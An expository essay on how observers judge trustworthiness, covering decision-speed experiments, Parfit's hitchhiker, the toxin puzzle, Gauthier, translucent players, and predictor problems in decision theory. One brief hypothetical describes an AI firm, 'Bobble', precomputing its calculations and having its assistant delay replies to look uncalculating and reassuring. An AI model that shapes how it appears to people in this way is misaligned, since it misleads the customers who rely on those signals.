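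Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, found that observers made the opposite mistake. Some of the 1,088 Americans they recruited online chose between a fair option, which paid 20 cents to each of two people, and a selfish one, which paid 30 cents to the chooser and 10 to the other person. In one version, the choosers knew which option was fair but could decide whether to look at the amounts. Observers, who earned 20 cents for a correct guess, overestimated by 23 percentage points how many of those who looked would choose selfishly. In fact, those who looked were no more selfish than people who were shown the amounts automatically.

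Only about 10 per cent of the choosers declined to look, which is too few to say much about them. Looking revealed so little partly because nearly everyone did it. The choosers also knew already that the selfish option would pay them more, whereas in Engeler and Raihani's experiment helping might have turned out to be free. Capraro and Kuilder suggest that some people who looked felt they had done something slightly wrong and made up for it by being generous.

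In a second experiment, 213 people reported how much they try to find out about the consequences before doing someone a favour in everyday life. Those who reported doing this more gave a stranger less of a 10-cent sum, as observers expected. The reported habit accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in giving, so it is a real clue but a poor basis for trusting any particular person.

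### What observers infer from the time taken

Observers often can't see whether someone has checked what they stand to lose, but they can see how long the person hesitates. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people to read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly, and Nate decided after long deliberation. Readers rated Justin's character better than Nate's when both men handed in the wallet, and worse when both kept the money. Each gap was about one standard deviation of the differences between readers' ratings of the two men.

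In their second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his motives, and takes either three seconds or three days to answer. Students judged her more harshly for accepting quickly than slowly, by roughly half a standard deviation. They judged her more favorably for refusing quickly than slowly, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which could be chance (p = 0.09). They took a fast answer to mean that she was certain, and therefore that one motive had easily outweighed the other.

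An earlier experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues had found the opposite for bad decisions. Its participants thought worse of a hospital director who took longer to decide whether to pay for a child's life-saving operation, whichever way he decided. But when Critcher and colleagues repeated the version in which he lets the child die, using the same wording, their 181 students wanted to punish the director more if he had decided quickly than if he had decided slowly. The average ratings were 4.15 and 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 9.

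Justin, Pamela and the director are invented characters, so these experiments measure trust but cannot show whether quick deciders deserve it. They show that deciding quickly strengthens whatever impression the act already gives. An agent that hurries to look committed will therefore look worse if observers disapprove of what it does.

When observers don't know what someone chose, a quick decision doesn't clearly show them whether the choice was generous or selfish. Evans and van de Calseyde (2017), in *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation*, told participants how quickly other people had decided what to contribute to a common pool. Across four studies, participants expected fast deciders to have been either very generous or very selfish. In the two studies that report moral judgements, they judged fast deciders less moral than slow ones. Participants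 also reacted more strongly to a partner's friendly or trustworthy face when the partner had decided quickly, and made more extreme choices themselves with such a partner.

Decision speed can reveal strong preferences to some extent. PsyPost's *Decision speed* describes an experiment in which observers watched people divide money with someone who had no say in the split. Observers who knew only how long each person had taken could judge that person's preferences accurately, reading fast decisions as strongly selfish or strongly generous and slow ones as conflicted. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments* (2022) analysed reaction times in three experiments and found that quick decisions went with behaviour that did not depend on what the partner did. Such behaviour could be unconditional defection as well as unconditional cooperation,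 so an agent checking for a partner who cooperates unconditionally needs evidence besides speed that the partner is cooperating.

### Speed under a deadline

Quick decisions might earn trust because people think that deliberation itself makes anyone more selfish. If so, a person forced to answer quickly should earn as much trust as one who chooses to. Cabrales, Espín and colleagues, in *Trustors’ disregard for trustees deciding quickly or slowly in three experiments*, tested this with 1,872 people playing trust games. The player who received the money had to decide how much to return either within ten seconds or after at least ten seconds, and the sender knew which rule applied.

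In the first experiment, 150 senders with $10 each sent an average of $4.92 to partners under time pressure and $4.54 to partners who had to wait, a difference that could easily be chance. Receivers who had to wait gave back about a dollar more for the same amount received, the reverse of what someone who distrusts deliberation would expect. In the two later experiments, where senders chose only whether to trust and receivers only whether to repay, the time limits had no clear effect on either choice.

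Evans and van de Calseyde found that decision times had no consistent effect on observers' expectations when an outside limit explained them. A quick decision is evidence of an agent's motives only if the agent could have taken longer. A firm that wants customers to notice how readily it agrees should therefore not give its staff a deadline for agreeing.

### Quick for the wrong reasons

The envelope game assumes that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues compare this assumption with the economist Robert Frank's theory of love, in which people visibly in love have bound themselves to stay. Critics objected that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues think their own assumption is more realistic, because people who weigh costs tend to ask questions or hesitate, and deliberation can raise the heart rate and widen the pupils.

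But an agent can weigh a decision beforehand. The colleague who agrees at once to proofread the paper may have seen it on someone's desk that morning and counted the pages. Bobble could do its calculations before its assistant met Alice, and set the assistant to reply after whatever delay customers found most reassuring. A fast answer is evidence that an agent is uncalculating only if the agent could not have known the question, or what agreeing would involve, much earlier.

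People adjust their speed for an audience. In another of Engeler and Raihani's experiments, participants decided whether to pay 5p to punish a cheat, and they took about 8 per cent less time when their partner would learn how fast they had been. Partners did not trust the fast punishers more, entrusting 47.4 per cent of their money to them and 49.2 per cent to slow ones, and the fast punishers gave back no more than the slow ones did. Engeler and Raihani did not time people deciding whether to help, so their replication supports Jordan and colleagues' finding about checking costs but does not test the one about speed.

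Critcher and colleagues note that a person may decide quickly because they did not understand what was at stake, or may do the right thing quickly because the alternative was not very tempting. In either case, an observer does not learn how the person would respond to a larger temptation. Someone who decides slowly may only be new to the problem. Critcher and colleagues warn that people with settled views on a moral issue may be too suspicious of others who need time to think about it.

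An agent that ignores its own costs might also be careless about its effects on others. Engeler and Raihani tested this by telling potential helpers the cost and letting them check how much good their help would do. Those who helped without checking received slightly more trust than those who checked (63.1 against 61.5 per cent of their partner's money) and gave back slightly more (48.2 against 45.4 per cent). Neither difference was clearly more than chance, but there was no sign that indifference to the result made them worse partners. A 2026 signalling model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* suggests why observers might not mind. In the model, contributing to a group project earns trust by showing a willingness to bear costs, even when the contribution benefits nobody.

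Looking closely at the payoffs before deciding is sometimes a good sign. In the 2025 experiments reported in *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, people who paid more attention to the other player's payoffs cooperated more often. Rearranging the payoffs on the screen changed both where people looked and how often they cooperated. An observer who knows only how long someone took to decide cannot tell whether they were considering their own payoffs or the other player's.

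## Keeping a commitment after it has been believed

Alice leaves the trust game because Bobble would do better to steal her savings once it had them. An agent without a bond or contract therefore needs another reason or motive to keep its word after it has received the benefit.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines breaking down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows this, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

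Parfit argues that the stranded driver cannot simply decide on the spot that he will pay his rescuer, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives figures for a harsher version. The traveller is dying, and being left behind would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000, which he would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town, and she judges whether people are lying with 99 per cent accuracy. If she is equally accurate with true and false promises, and drives off whenever she thinks she has heard a lie, a traveller who would pay loses his life one time in 100 and $1,000 the rest of the time, an expected loss of $10,990. A traveller who would not pay gets a free ride one time in 100 and is left behind the rest of the time, an expected loss of $990,000. It is better to be the kind of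 traveller who pays whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent, which is barely better than chance.

Those sums compare two kinds of traveller before the driver has decided. Once in town, the traveller no longer risks being left in the desert and only has to choose between paying $1,000 and keeping it.

### The toxin puzzle

Many people feel that the traveller should pay because he would otherwise be cheating someone who saved his life. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which nobody would be cheated. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are free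 to change your mind after that.

A day's illness is worth enduring for $1 million, but by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you plan tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you do not intend to drink. The contract excludes arrangements such as hiring someone to kill you if you fail to drink or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention.

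Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. If it were just an order you gave yourself, you could give the order at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to actually drink it. Kavka thinks that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

The puzzle remains even if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, put the cost of the illness at $100,000 and supposed that the machine recognises 90 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of lies. Someone who intends to drink the toxin, says so and then drinks it can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Someone who falsely claims the intention can expect $200,000. Intending to drink is therefore worth more, but a clear-headed person cannot form the intention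 just by knowing this. Wapner notes that researchers could test people with a real lie detector, but knows of no such experiment.

### Gauthier's case for keeping one's word

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that Kavka and Parfit's traveller both had the wrong idea of rationality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two kinds of self-interested agent. A straightforward maximiser takes the best option available at each decision. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because others will make agreements with them that they wouldn't make with straightforward maximisers.

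Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rebuilt the argument around a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Each would gain if they harvested both farms together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and she cares nothing for her neighbour, so once he has helped her she has nothing to gain by helping him. The argument runs as follows:

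1. The farmer's aim is that her life should go as well as possible.
2. She would gain from her neighbour's help even if she had to return it. He judges sincerity well and she deceives badly, so only a sincere assurance will persuade him.
3. To give a sincere assurance, she must intend to return the help and believe that she will.
4. If she is rational and knows it, she cannot believe that she will do something she will have sufficient reason not to do.
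5. If rationality requires her always to do what is best from that moment on, she cannot give the assurance, and she harvests alone.
6. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes her life go best. This includes the effects of the acts it leads her to choose and of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
7. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it. It is therefore rational for her to return the help.

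Parfit and Kavka could accept the first five steps, which describe the trap the hitchhiker is in. The argument depends mostly on the sixth. Gauthier supports it with a variation on the toxin puzzle, in which you could have yourself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube set to pour the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If that would win you the million, it would be well worth an uncomfortable night. Simply making up your mind to drink the toxin would be easier still, and Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The comparison is not decisive, because someone strapped to a couch has no choice to make in the morning.

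Gauthier thinks a rational agent may break a foolish promise, meaning one that would leave her worse off if she kept it than if she had never made it. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may stay at home. But someone who offers $100 for an object that is worth that much to her must pay, even if she later realises that the seller would have taken $50. The hitchhiker must pay too, since he is far better off than if he had promised nothing.

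By the same test, carrying out a threat that has failed is usually irrational, because it leaves the agent worse off than if she had never threatened. The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose exchanging help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so she would like to promise. But if it turned out to be worth nothing, she would break her word, and a neighbour who could not take that risk would refuse to help.

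Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to whole policies. An agent may then keep an unlucky promise, or carry out a failed threat, as long as the policy behind it leaves her better off than having no such policy. The test still rules out a threat if carrying it out would harm her more than the policy could ever benefit her. He had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence, but conceded that it was more limited than he had recognised.

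### How readable an agent must be

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge better than chance, but not with certainty, whether they are disposed to cooperate. How translucent an agent must be for honesty to be in its interest depends on how much it could gain by cheating.

Suppose Alice trusts an honest firm with probability p and a thief with probability q. An honest firm earns 25p on average and a thief earns 150q, so honesty is more profitable only if p is more than six times q. If Alice identifies both kinds of firm equally well, she must be right more than six-sevenths of the time, or about 86 per cent, for honesty to be more profitable. The hitchhiker's driver needed to be right only slightly more than half the time because the fare was tiny compared with the value of the rescue.

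Alice's reading of a firm must also be accurate enough for her to act on, which means leaving her at least 80 per cent sure that the firm is honest. If half of all firms are honest and her accuracy is 86 per cent, then 86 per cent of the firms that look honest to her are honest, and she can trust them. If only a quarter are honest, the figure falls to 67 per cent. She then walks out whatever she sees, so a firm gains nothing by being honest. To trust any firm in that population, she would need to be right more than 92 per cent of the time.

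Constrained maximisers have a harder task because they must recognise each other. In the prisoner's dilemma that Han and colleagues used, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it is fooled into cooperating with probability q. Otherwise, both players defect.

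A constrained maximiser then gains rp − (1 − r)q on average, and a straightforward one gains 2rq. The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, they must do so more than 11 times as often, so the disposition is much harder to establish than to maintain.

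### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

The opposing view accepts that it can be rational to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to pay the driver. Parfit's best example, taken from Schelling, is an armed robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. The father takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and begs the robber to go on. Threats no longer work on the father, so the robber can only flee.

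It was rational for the father to take the drug, and it would have been irrational to reverse its effects while the robber was there. But what he did under its influence was still irrational. So it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to lose it, even when acting on it is irrational.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to beliefs. Suppose a purely self-interested person would benefit from believing that keeping costly promises is rational. If rationality is only self-interest, the belief is false. If it isn't, the benefit of holding the belief is no evidence that it is true. Similarly, a dying man might pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, but the belief could comfort him only if he forgot how he got it.

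On this view, the traveller at the cash machine may be glad to be someone who pays and still regard the payment as a loss that comes with that character. A rational agent who cannot change his character should change his options or his payoffs in advance, perhaps by leaving his watch with the driver as security.

Gauthier admits that this position is consistent but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat the agent's own aim when another account of rationality would not. Parfit's drugged father can barely deliberate, while the traveller in town is thinking clearly, and this difference also matters. Still, Parfit seems right that the benefits of a disposition do not by themselves justify each act that comes from it.

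The driver only wants to know whether the traveller will pay, so she doesn't need to settle what "rational" means. Parfit's version of self-interest also implies that he should make himself trustworthy if he can. But if he thinks paying is irrational and can still reconsider in town, she would be safer with the watch.

### What four decision theories recommend

Decision theorists disagree about the hitchhiker because they disagree about what he should hold fixed when he compares paying with refusing.

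| Theory the traveller follows | How he judges paying, once in town | Does he pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | By its effects. Paying now cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened. | No |
| Evidential | By what it would be evidence of. He already knows he is safe, so paying is only a sign that he will be $1,000 poorer. | No |
| Functional | As the output of a decision procedure that the driver has modelled. If the output were "refuse", she would have left him behind. | Yes |
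| Updateless | As part of the policy that looked best before he knew whether she would rescue him. | Yes |

A driver who can read the first two travellers will refuse to take them, so each "dies in the desert", in the words of Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. Both would gladly sign a binding contract if offered one in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares, who devised functional decision theory, argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. Functional decision theory overlaps with the updateless approach, and the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses whole policies.

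A functional agent pays only if the driver's prediction depends on what his decision procedure would do. If she judged him by an honest-looking face he was born with, his decision would not affect her prediction, and he would keep the money. He must also work out what would have happened if his decision procedure had produced a different output. This is an odd question because the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so it is rather like asking what would follow if a correct sum had come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering it, and say that identifying such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

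### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank offered a solution that needs no new account of rationality, because emotions can change an agent's payoffs. iCog illustrates this with someone tempted to cheat on a partner, who will gain only if the pleasure outweighs the combined material losses, damage to reputation and emotional burden. Likewise, a traveller who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt for not paying does best to pay.

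If the hitchhiker's emotions also show in ways that are hard to fake, the driver can see in the desert that the hitchhiker will pay in town. Anger can make a threat believable in the same way, since a person in an uncontrollable rage may well keep fighting even when it leaves them worse off. Gauthier's opponents ask for a change in payoffs, and Frank's proposal provides it without a contract or a deposit.

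Parfit points out that a purely self-interested agent may do best of all by only appearing trustworthy, keeping the promises that people can check and breaking others in secret. Evolution should favour convincing fakes for the same reason. By Spence's condition, a blush or smile remains evidence of honesty only if a cheat would lose more by faking it than they would gain.

People can, to some extent, tell genuine expressions of emotion from false ones, according to studies cited by iCog. In one study, young children distinguished real smiles from fake ones and expected the people with real smiles to be kinder. On a television game show, contestants' spontaneous promises helped predict whether they would cooperate. However, recognising a real smile is not enough to predict whether someone will steal, because a thief may be genuinely pleased to meet his victim.

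Wapner estimates that current methods of lie detection, such as polygraphs and brain imaging, are between 70 and 80 per cent accurate, but warns that the true figure is hard to establish. That would be more than enough for the hitchhiker's driver, but too low for Bobble to earn more from honesty than from theft. At 75 per cent accuracy, a firm that steals would expect $37,500 and an honest one $18,750.

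### Translucent players

Game theorists usually assume that if one player switches strategy, the others carry on as before. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In its example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm's board decides in private, but its decision has a probability ε of leaking, and each firm believes the other would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing too. A firm that doesn't otherwise expect to be sued therefore has no reason to sue if εp is greater than r. If r is 1 and p is 20, a leak probability of just over 5 per cent is enough.

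In the general model, a player has a separate set of beliefs about the others for each strategy she might switch to. Her strategy is rational if she expects its payoff to be at least as high as that of any alternative, judging each by the beliefs that go with it. A strategy can therefore be rational under some beliefs unless its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, so cooperating is rational for a player who expects the other to make the same choice she does.

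Repeating the test can narrow the options further. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 always earns 1, while announcing any other number earns at least 1.5, so both players can rule out 1. The same reasoning then eliminates 2, and so on until only 10 is left.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) used the idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers in experiments. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay c to give the other player b. Suppose she plans to cooperate and thinks her partner will too, with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, her partner would notice with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she should cooperate if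 αβb is greater than c. If c is 1, b is 3 and β is 0.6, α must be above about 56 per cent. If b rises to 10, α need only be above about 17 per cent. People in experiments also cooperate more as the benefit grows relative to the cost.

Here α is the player's own estimate of how readable she is, which Capraro and Halpern did not measure. It may well be too high, since liars in experiments they cite overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They suggest that people bring habits from face-to-face life into anonymous experiments, where nobody can see their faces. A partner can benefit from this overestimate only until the player learns that she is harder to read than she thought.

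Translucency also stops mattering once the other side has acted. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 63 per cent of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice and 90 per cent defected when they did. The hitchhiker in town likewise knows what the driver chose. Fear of giving himself away might have stopped him from planning to cheat while the driver was still deciding, but he can no longer lose the ride by revealing his intentions.

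## Deciding early enough to be simulated

The driver in the desert can judge the hitchhiker only by his face and voice. If he were a computer program, she could run a copy of him and see whether the copy paid. But a program may take a very long time to decide, so one that would benefit from being simulated has to decide before the agent checking it runs out of computing time.

### The limited predictor problem

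The limited predictor problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can run the agent for only N steps. The predictor copies the agent's program and runs the copy on a description of the problem. If the copy chooses only the second box by step N, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in that box. If the copy chooses both boxes, or is still running at step N, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both and leaves the second box empty. The agent then makes its own choice.

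| | Agent decides within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| It takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| It takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent goes through the same steps as its copy. If it needs N + 1 steps to decide to take only the second box, the copy was still running when the predictor stopped after N steps, so the box is empty. The agent gets nothing, though it would have earned $1 million by making the same choice one step earlier, or $1,000 by taking both boxes.

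An agent may not know what N is. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 no matter when the agent decides, while taking one is worth $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that it has decided in time. One-boxing is therefore better if that chance is above 0.1 per cent. But estimating the chance also takes time.

### Working out the answer in time

A program that takes only the second box without any thought will get the million unless N is tiny. But it would also take only that box if a coin toss had decided whether to fill it, and would then lose $1,000. It is harder to write a general program that works out what kind of problem it faces and still finishes in time. One approach is to give the agent the code for the whole situation, including the predictor, and have it search for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it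 can prove. Whether this works depends on the agent's equipment and on N.

The approach works if the agent has a halting oracle, a device that instantly reports whether any given program would ever stop, and which no real computer can contain. The agent can ask the oracle whether a program searching for the proof would stop, instead of running the search itself. Its running time is then short and has a provable upper limit. If that limit is below N, the agent can establish that the predictor will predict it correctly, and it takes one box. The predictor also needs the oracle, because it has to run the agent's code.

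Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and for most values of N it will be too late. Most large numbers are algorithmically random, meaning that they can't be described much more briefly than by writing out their digits. The predictor's code must contain N, and a proof about the situation must include that code, so the proof is longer than N written out. For example, 781,394 has 20 binary digits. There are more than a million binary strings shorter than that, so an agent that tried every possible proof in order of length would use up its 781,394 steps before reaching one long enough. Raising N doesn't help, because each extra binary digit doubles both the time allowed and the number of strings to search.

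The search can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition. A number such as 10^(10^(10^1000)) takes only a few symbols to write, so the proof can be short and the agent can find it long before step N. The agent also needs a formula for how long its search could take, so that it can prove it will finish in time. In one version, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the proof, so finding a proof of 1,000 symbols might take about 10^(10^1000) steps. No physical computer could run that long, so the agent solves the problem only in principle.

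The method shows that an agent can choose how long to think as well as what to do. The agent works out how its payoff depends on its action and its running time, then picks the best combination.

### When more computing power makes an agent poorer

Besides losing time, an agent that thinks for longer can do worse because of what it finds out. This happens in a puzzle known as "agent simulates predictor", where the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to run the predictor's program and see its prediction. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but it can reason about the agent in general terms, just as someone can tell that a good chess program will take an undefended queen without repeating the program's calculations.

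An agent that works out the prediction before choosing takes both boxes whatever it finds, because that gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the second box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to work out the prediction might have taken only the second box and received $1,000,000.

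*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a bargaining game with the same feature. A person and a powerful program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person cannot simulate the program but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing. The person therefore gets $9 and the program gets $1, even though the program is the better predictor.

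Predicting the other player is often an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors it guarantees a win, so two programs that could read each other's code would each try to make their move hard to work out, perhaps by scrambling a number repeatedly until their time had almost run out. But being able to predict the other player is a handicap when that player gains by foreseeing that the agent will adapt to its prediction.

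A powerful agent could avoid this handicap by using less of its power, but only if the other side could tell that it was going to hold back. Anyone who knows how slow a machine is can rely on it being unable to calculate the prediction in time. A fast machine is held back only by its own rules, so the other side has to know what those rules are and that the machine will follow them. In the number game, a program that always writes 5 would get $5 against a person who knew this, but nothing against one who still wrote 9.

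The online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* records a disagreement about whether a good decision theory should have to solve the puzzle, which one participant credited to the AI researcher Gary Drescher. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the result depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but "agent simulates predictor" seems not to be, because the predictor may be wrong about an agent whose reasoning is too complex. One reply was that if the puzzle came up many times, a predictor that learned from experience would recognise any steady pattern in the agent's choices, however complex the code behind them. Another was that the puzzle captures something about real bargaining and is worth solving whether or not it is fair. That seems the better answer, since an agent can choose how long to think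 and others can respond to that choice.

### Stronger axioms or a longer search

Two precisely defined versions of Newcomb's problem show where the powerful agent goes wrong. In each, the agent and the predictor decide by searching for proofs. One can search proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The other can search only proofs up to some large fixed length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it can prove that PA never proves anything false.

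The predictor fills the second box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions would get it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it gets the million:

1. The agent can prove that if PA proves it will take one box, then it will.
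2. It can also prove the converse. Its own search is finite, so PA can prove what it does by listing every step.
3. The agent therefore knows that the predictor will be right, and finds no proof that any action would get it $1,001,000.
4. It does find a proof that taking one box would get it $1,000,000, so it takes one box.
5. The predictor finds a proof of this and fills the box.

When the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent gets $1,000:

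1. The predictor's search is now the finite one, so the agent can follow it step by step in PA and prove what the predictor did.
2. The agent cannot prove in PA that everything ZFC proves is true, so it has no proof that the prediction must match its choice.
3. If the box is full, it proves that taking both boxes would get it $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both would get it $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes in either case.
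4. The predictor can prove all this quickly in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

In the second version, the agent can check every step of the predictor's work but has no proof that the predictor's methods are reliable. The agent is arguably right to take both boxes when it has no grounds for trusting those methods. Still, it loses $999,000 by treating the prediction as settled and unrelated to its own choice.

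### Logical time

Decision theorists sometimes describe these cases in terms of logical time, which orders events by how much computation comes before them instead of by the clock. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines the next few moves, sees that she would lose and moves a different piece. The imagined game comes before her actual move in logical time, because her move depends on how it turned out. Similarly, if a predictor runs a copy of an agent on Monday to decide how to fill a box, the agent's decision comes before the filling of the box in logical time, even if the agent doesn't choose until Friday.

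An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later than it in logical time, which is not always wise. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so it is better to be the driver being predicted. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent makes itself logically later than the prediction, so it can no longer influence it.

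Logical time is an informal idea, and the two proof-searching games show one of its limits. If "earlier" means having a shorter proof, the order depends on the axioms used. In the second game, the predictor's search is short, so to an agent reasoning in PA, the search seems to come before the agent's choice. But the predictor's stronger axioms give it a short proof of what the agent will do, so the prediction also depends on the choice.

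A commitment can be early in logical time even if it comes late by the clock. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who steals the original code of a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it, but will release it only if confident that the system would pay. After the theft, the system can rewrite itself to never pay blackmailers. A system that follows causal decision theory does not do so, because nothing it does now can change the code in the researcher's hands. The researcher can tell this from the stolen code, and releases the virus.

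Another system might realise that the stolen copy reasons exactly as it does. If the system decides to rewrite itself, the copy will reach the same decision when the researcher runs it, and the researcher will keep the virus in the drawer. Although the system rewrites itself after the theft, the stolen code already determines that it will do so.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

An updateless agent would refuse to pay the blackmailer even without rewriting itself, because refusing is the policy that looked best before it learned the virus was out. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent can do anything an ordinary agent can, because its policy can be to respond to each fact as it learns it.

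To be updateless about a calculation, an agent has to choose its policy before it knows the answer. Abram Demski, a decision theorist, proposed a way of doing this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, and improves them the longer it runs. The agent decides in four steps:

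1. It runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It uses these rough probabilities to choose a policy, which says how to act on whatever the inductor finds later.
3. It runs the inductor for much longer.
4. It applies the policy to the results.

In "agent simulates predictor", suppose the predictor has enough computing power to repeat the agent's first two steps but not the third. At the second step, the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it can estimate that the predictor will respond to whichever policy the agent chooses. It therefore chooses to take one box whatever it learns later. By the fourth step, it may well know what is in the box, but this does no harm because its policy is to take one box anyway.

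The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. Suppose it fills the second box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take only that box. The agent can then commit to taking only the second box with a probability of just over 95 per cent, and both boxes otherwise. It always gets the million, plus the extra $1,000 in almost 5 per cent of cases, for an average of about $1,000,050.

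If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 1, so the agent always takes one box. If a checking agent uses a fixed cutoff, the committing agent has a reason to be only just reliable enough to meet it, as when Bobble bound itself to cooperate 81 times in 100.

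### How early to decide

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", because it works only if the first step lasts the right length of time, and the theory doesn't determine that length. The agent will already know the prediction if it chooses its policy too late, but its probabilities will be close to guesses if it chooses too early. In an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration* (2017), he worried about "losing everything to the madness of the early stages".

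Suppose that thinking for longer makes an agent more likely to recognise that it should take one box, but makes the predictor less likely to be able to follow its reasoning. If the agent doesn't recognise that it should take one box, it takes both and gets $1,000. If it does, but the predictor can't follow its reasoning, it takes one box and gets nothing.

| Steps before choosing a policy | Chance the agent sees it should take one box | Chance the predictor can follow | Average payoff |
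|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% | $600,400 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | $891,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1% | $10,000 |

The best of these is 1,000 steps, but a real agent wouldn't have the table. It would have to estimate the figures, which would use up some of that time.

The right moment to decide also depends on the problem. Suppose a predictor will check a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid $100 had it been odd. Before the agent knows the digit, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once it knows the digit is odd, it would only lose $100 by paying. The agent has plenty of time to choose its policy if the digit is hard to calculate, but if the digit is easy to calculate, it must choose almost at once, while it still takes many absurd possibilities seriously.

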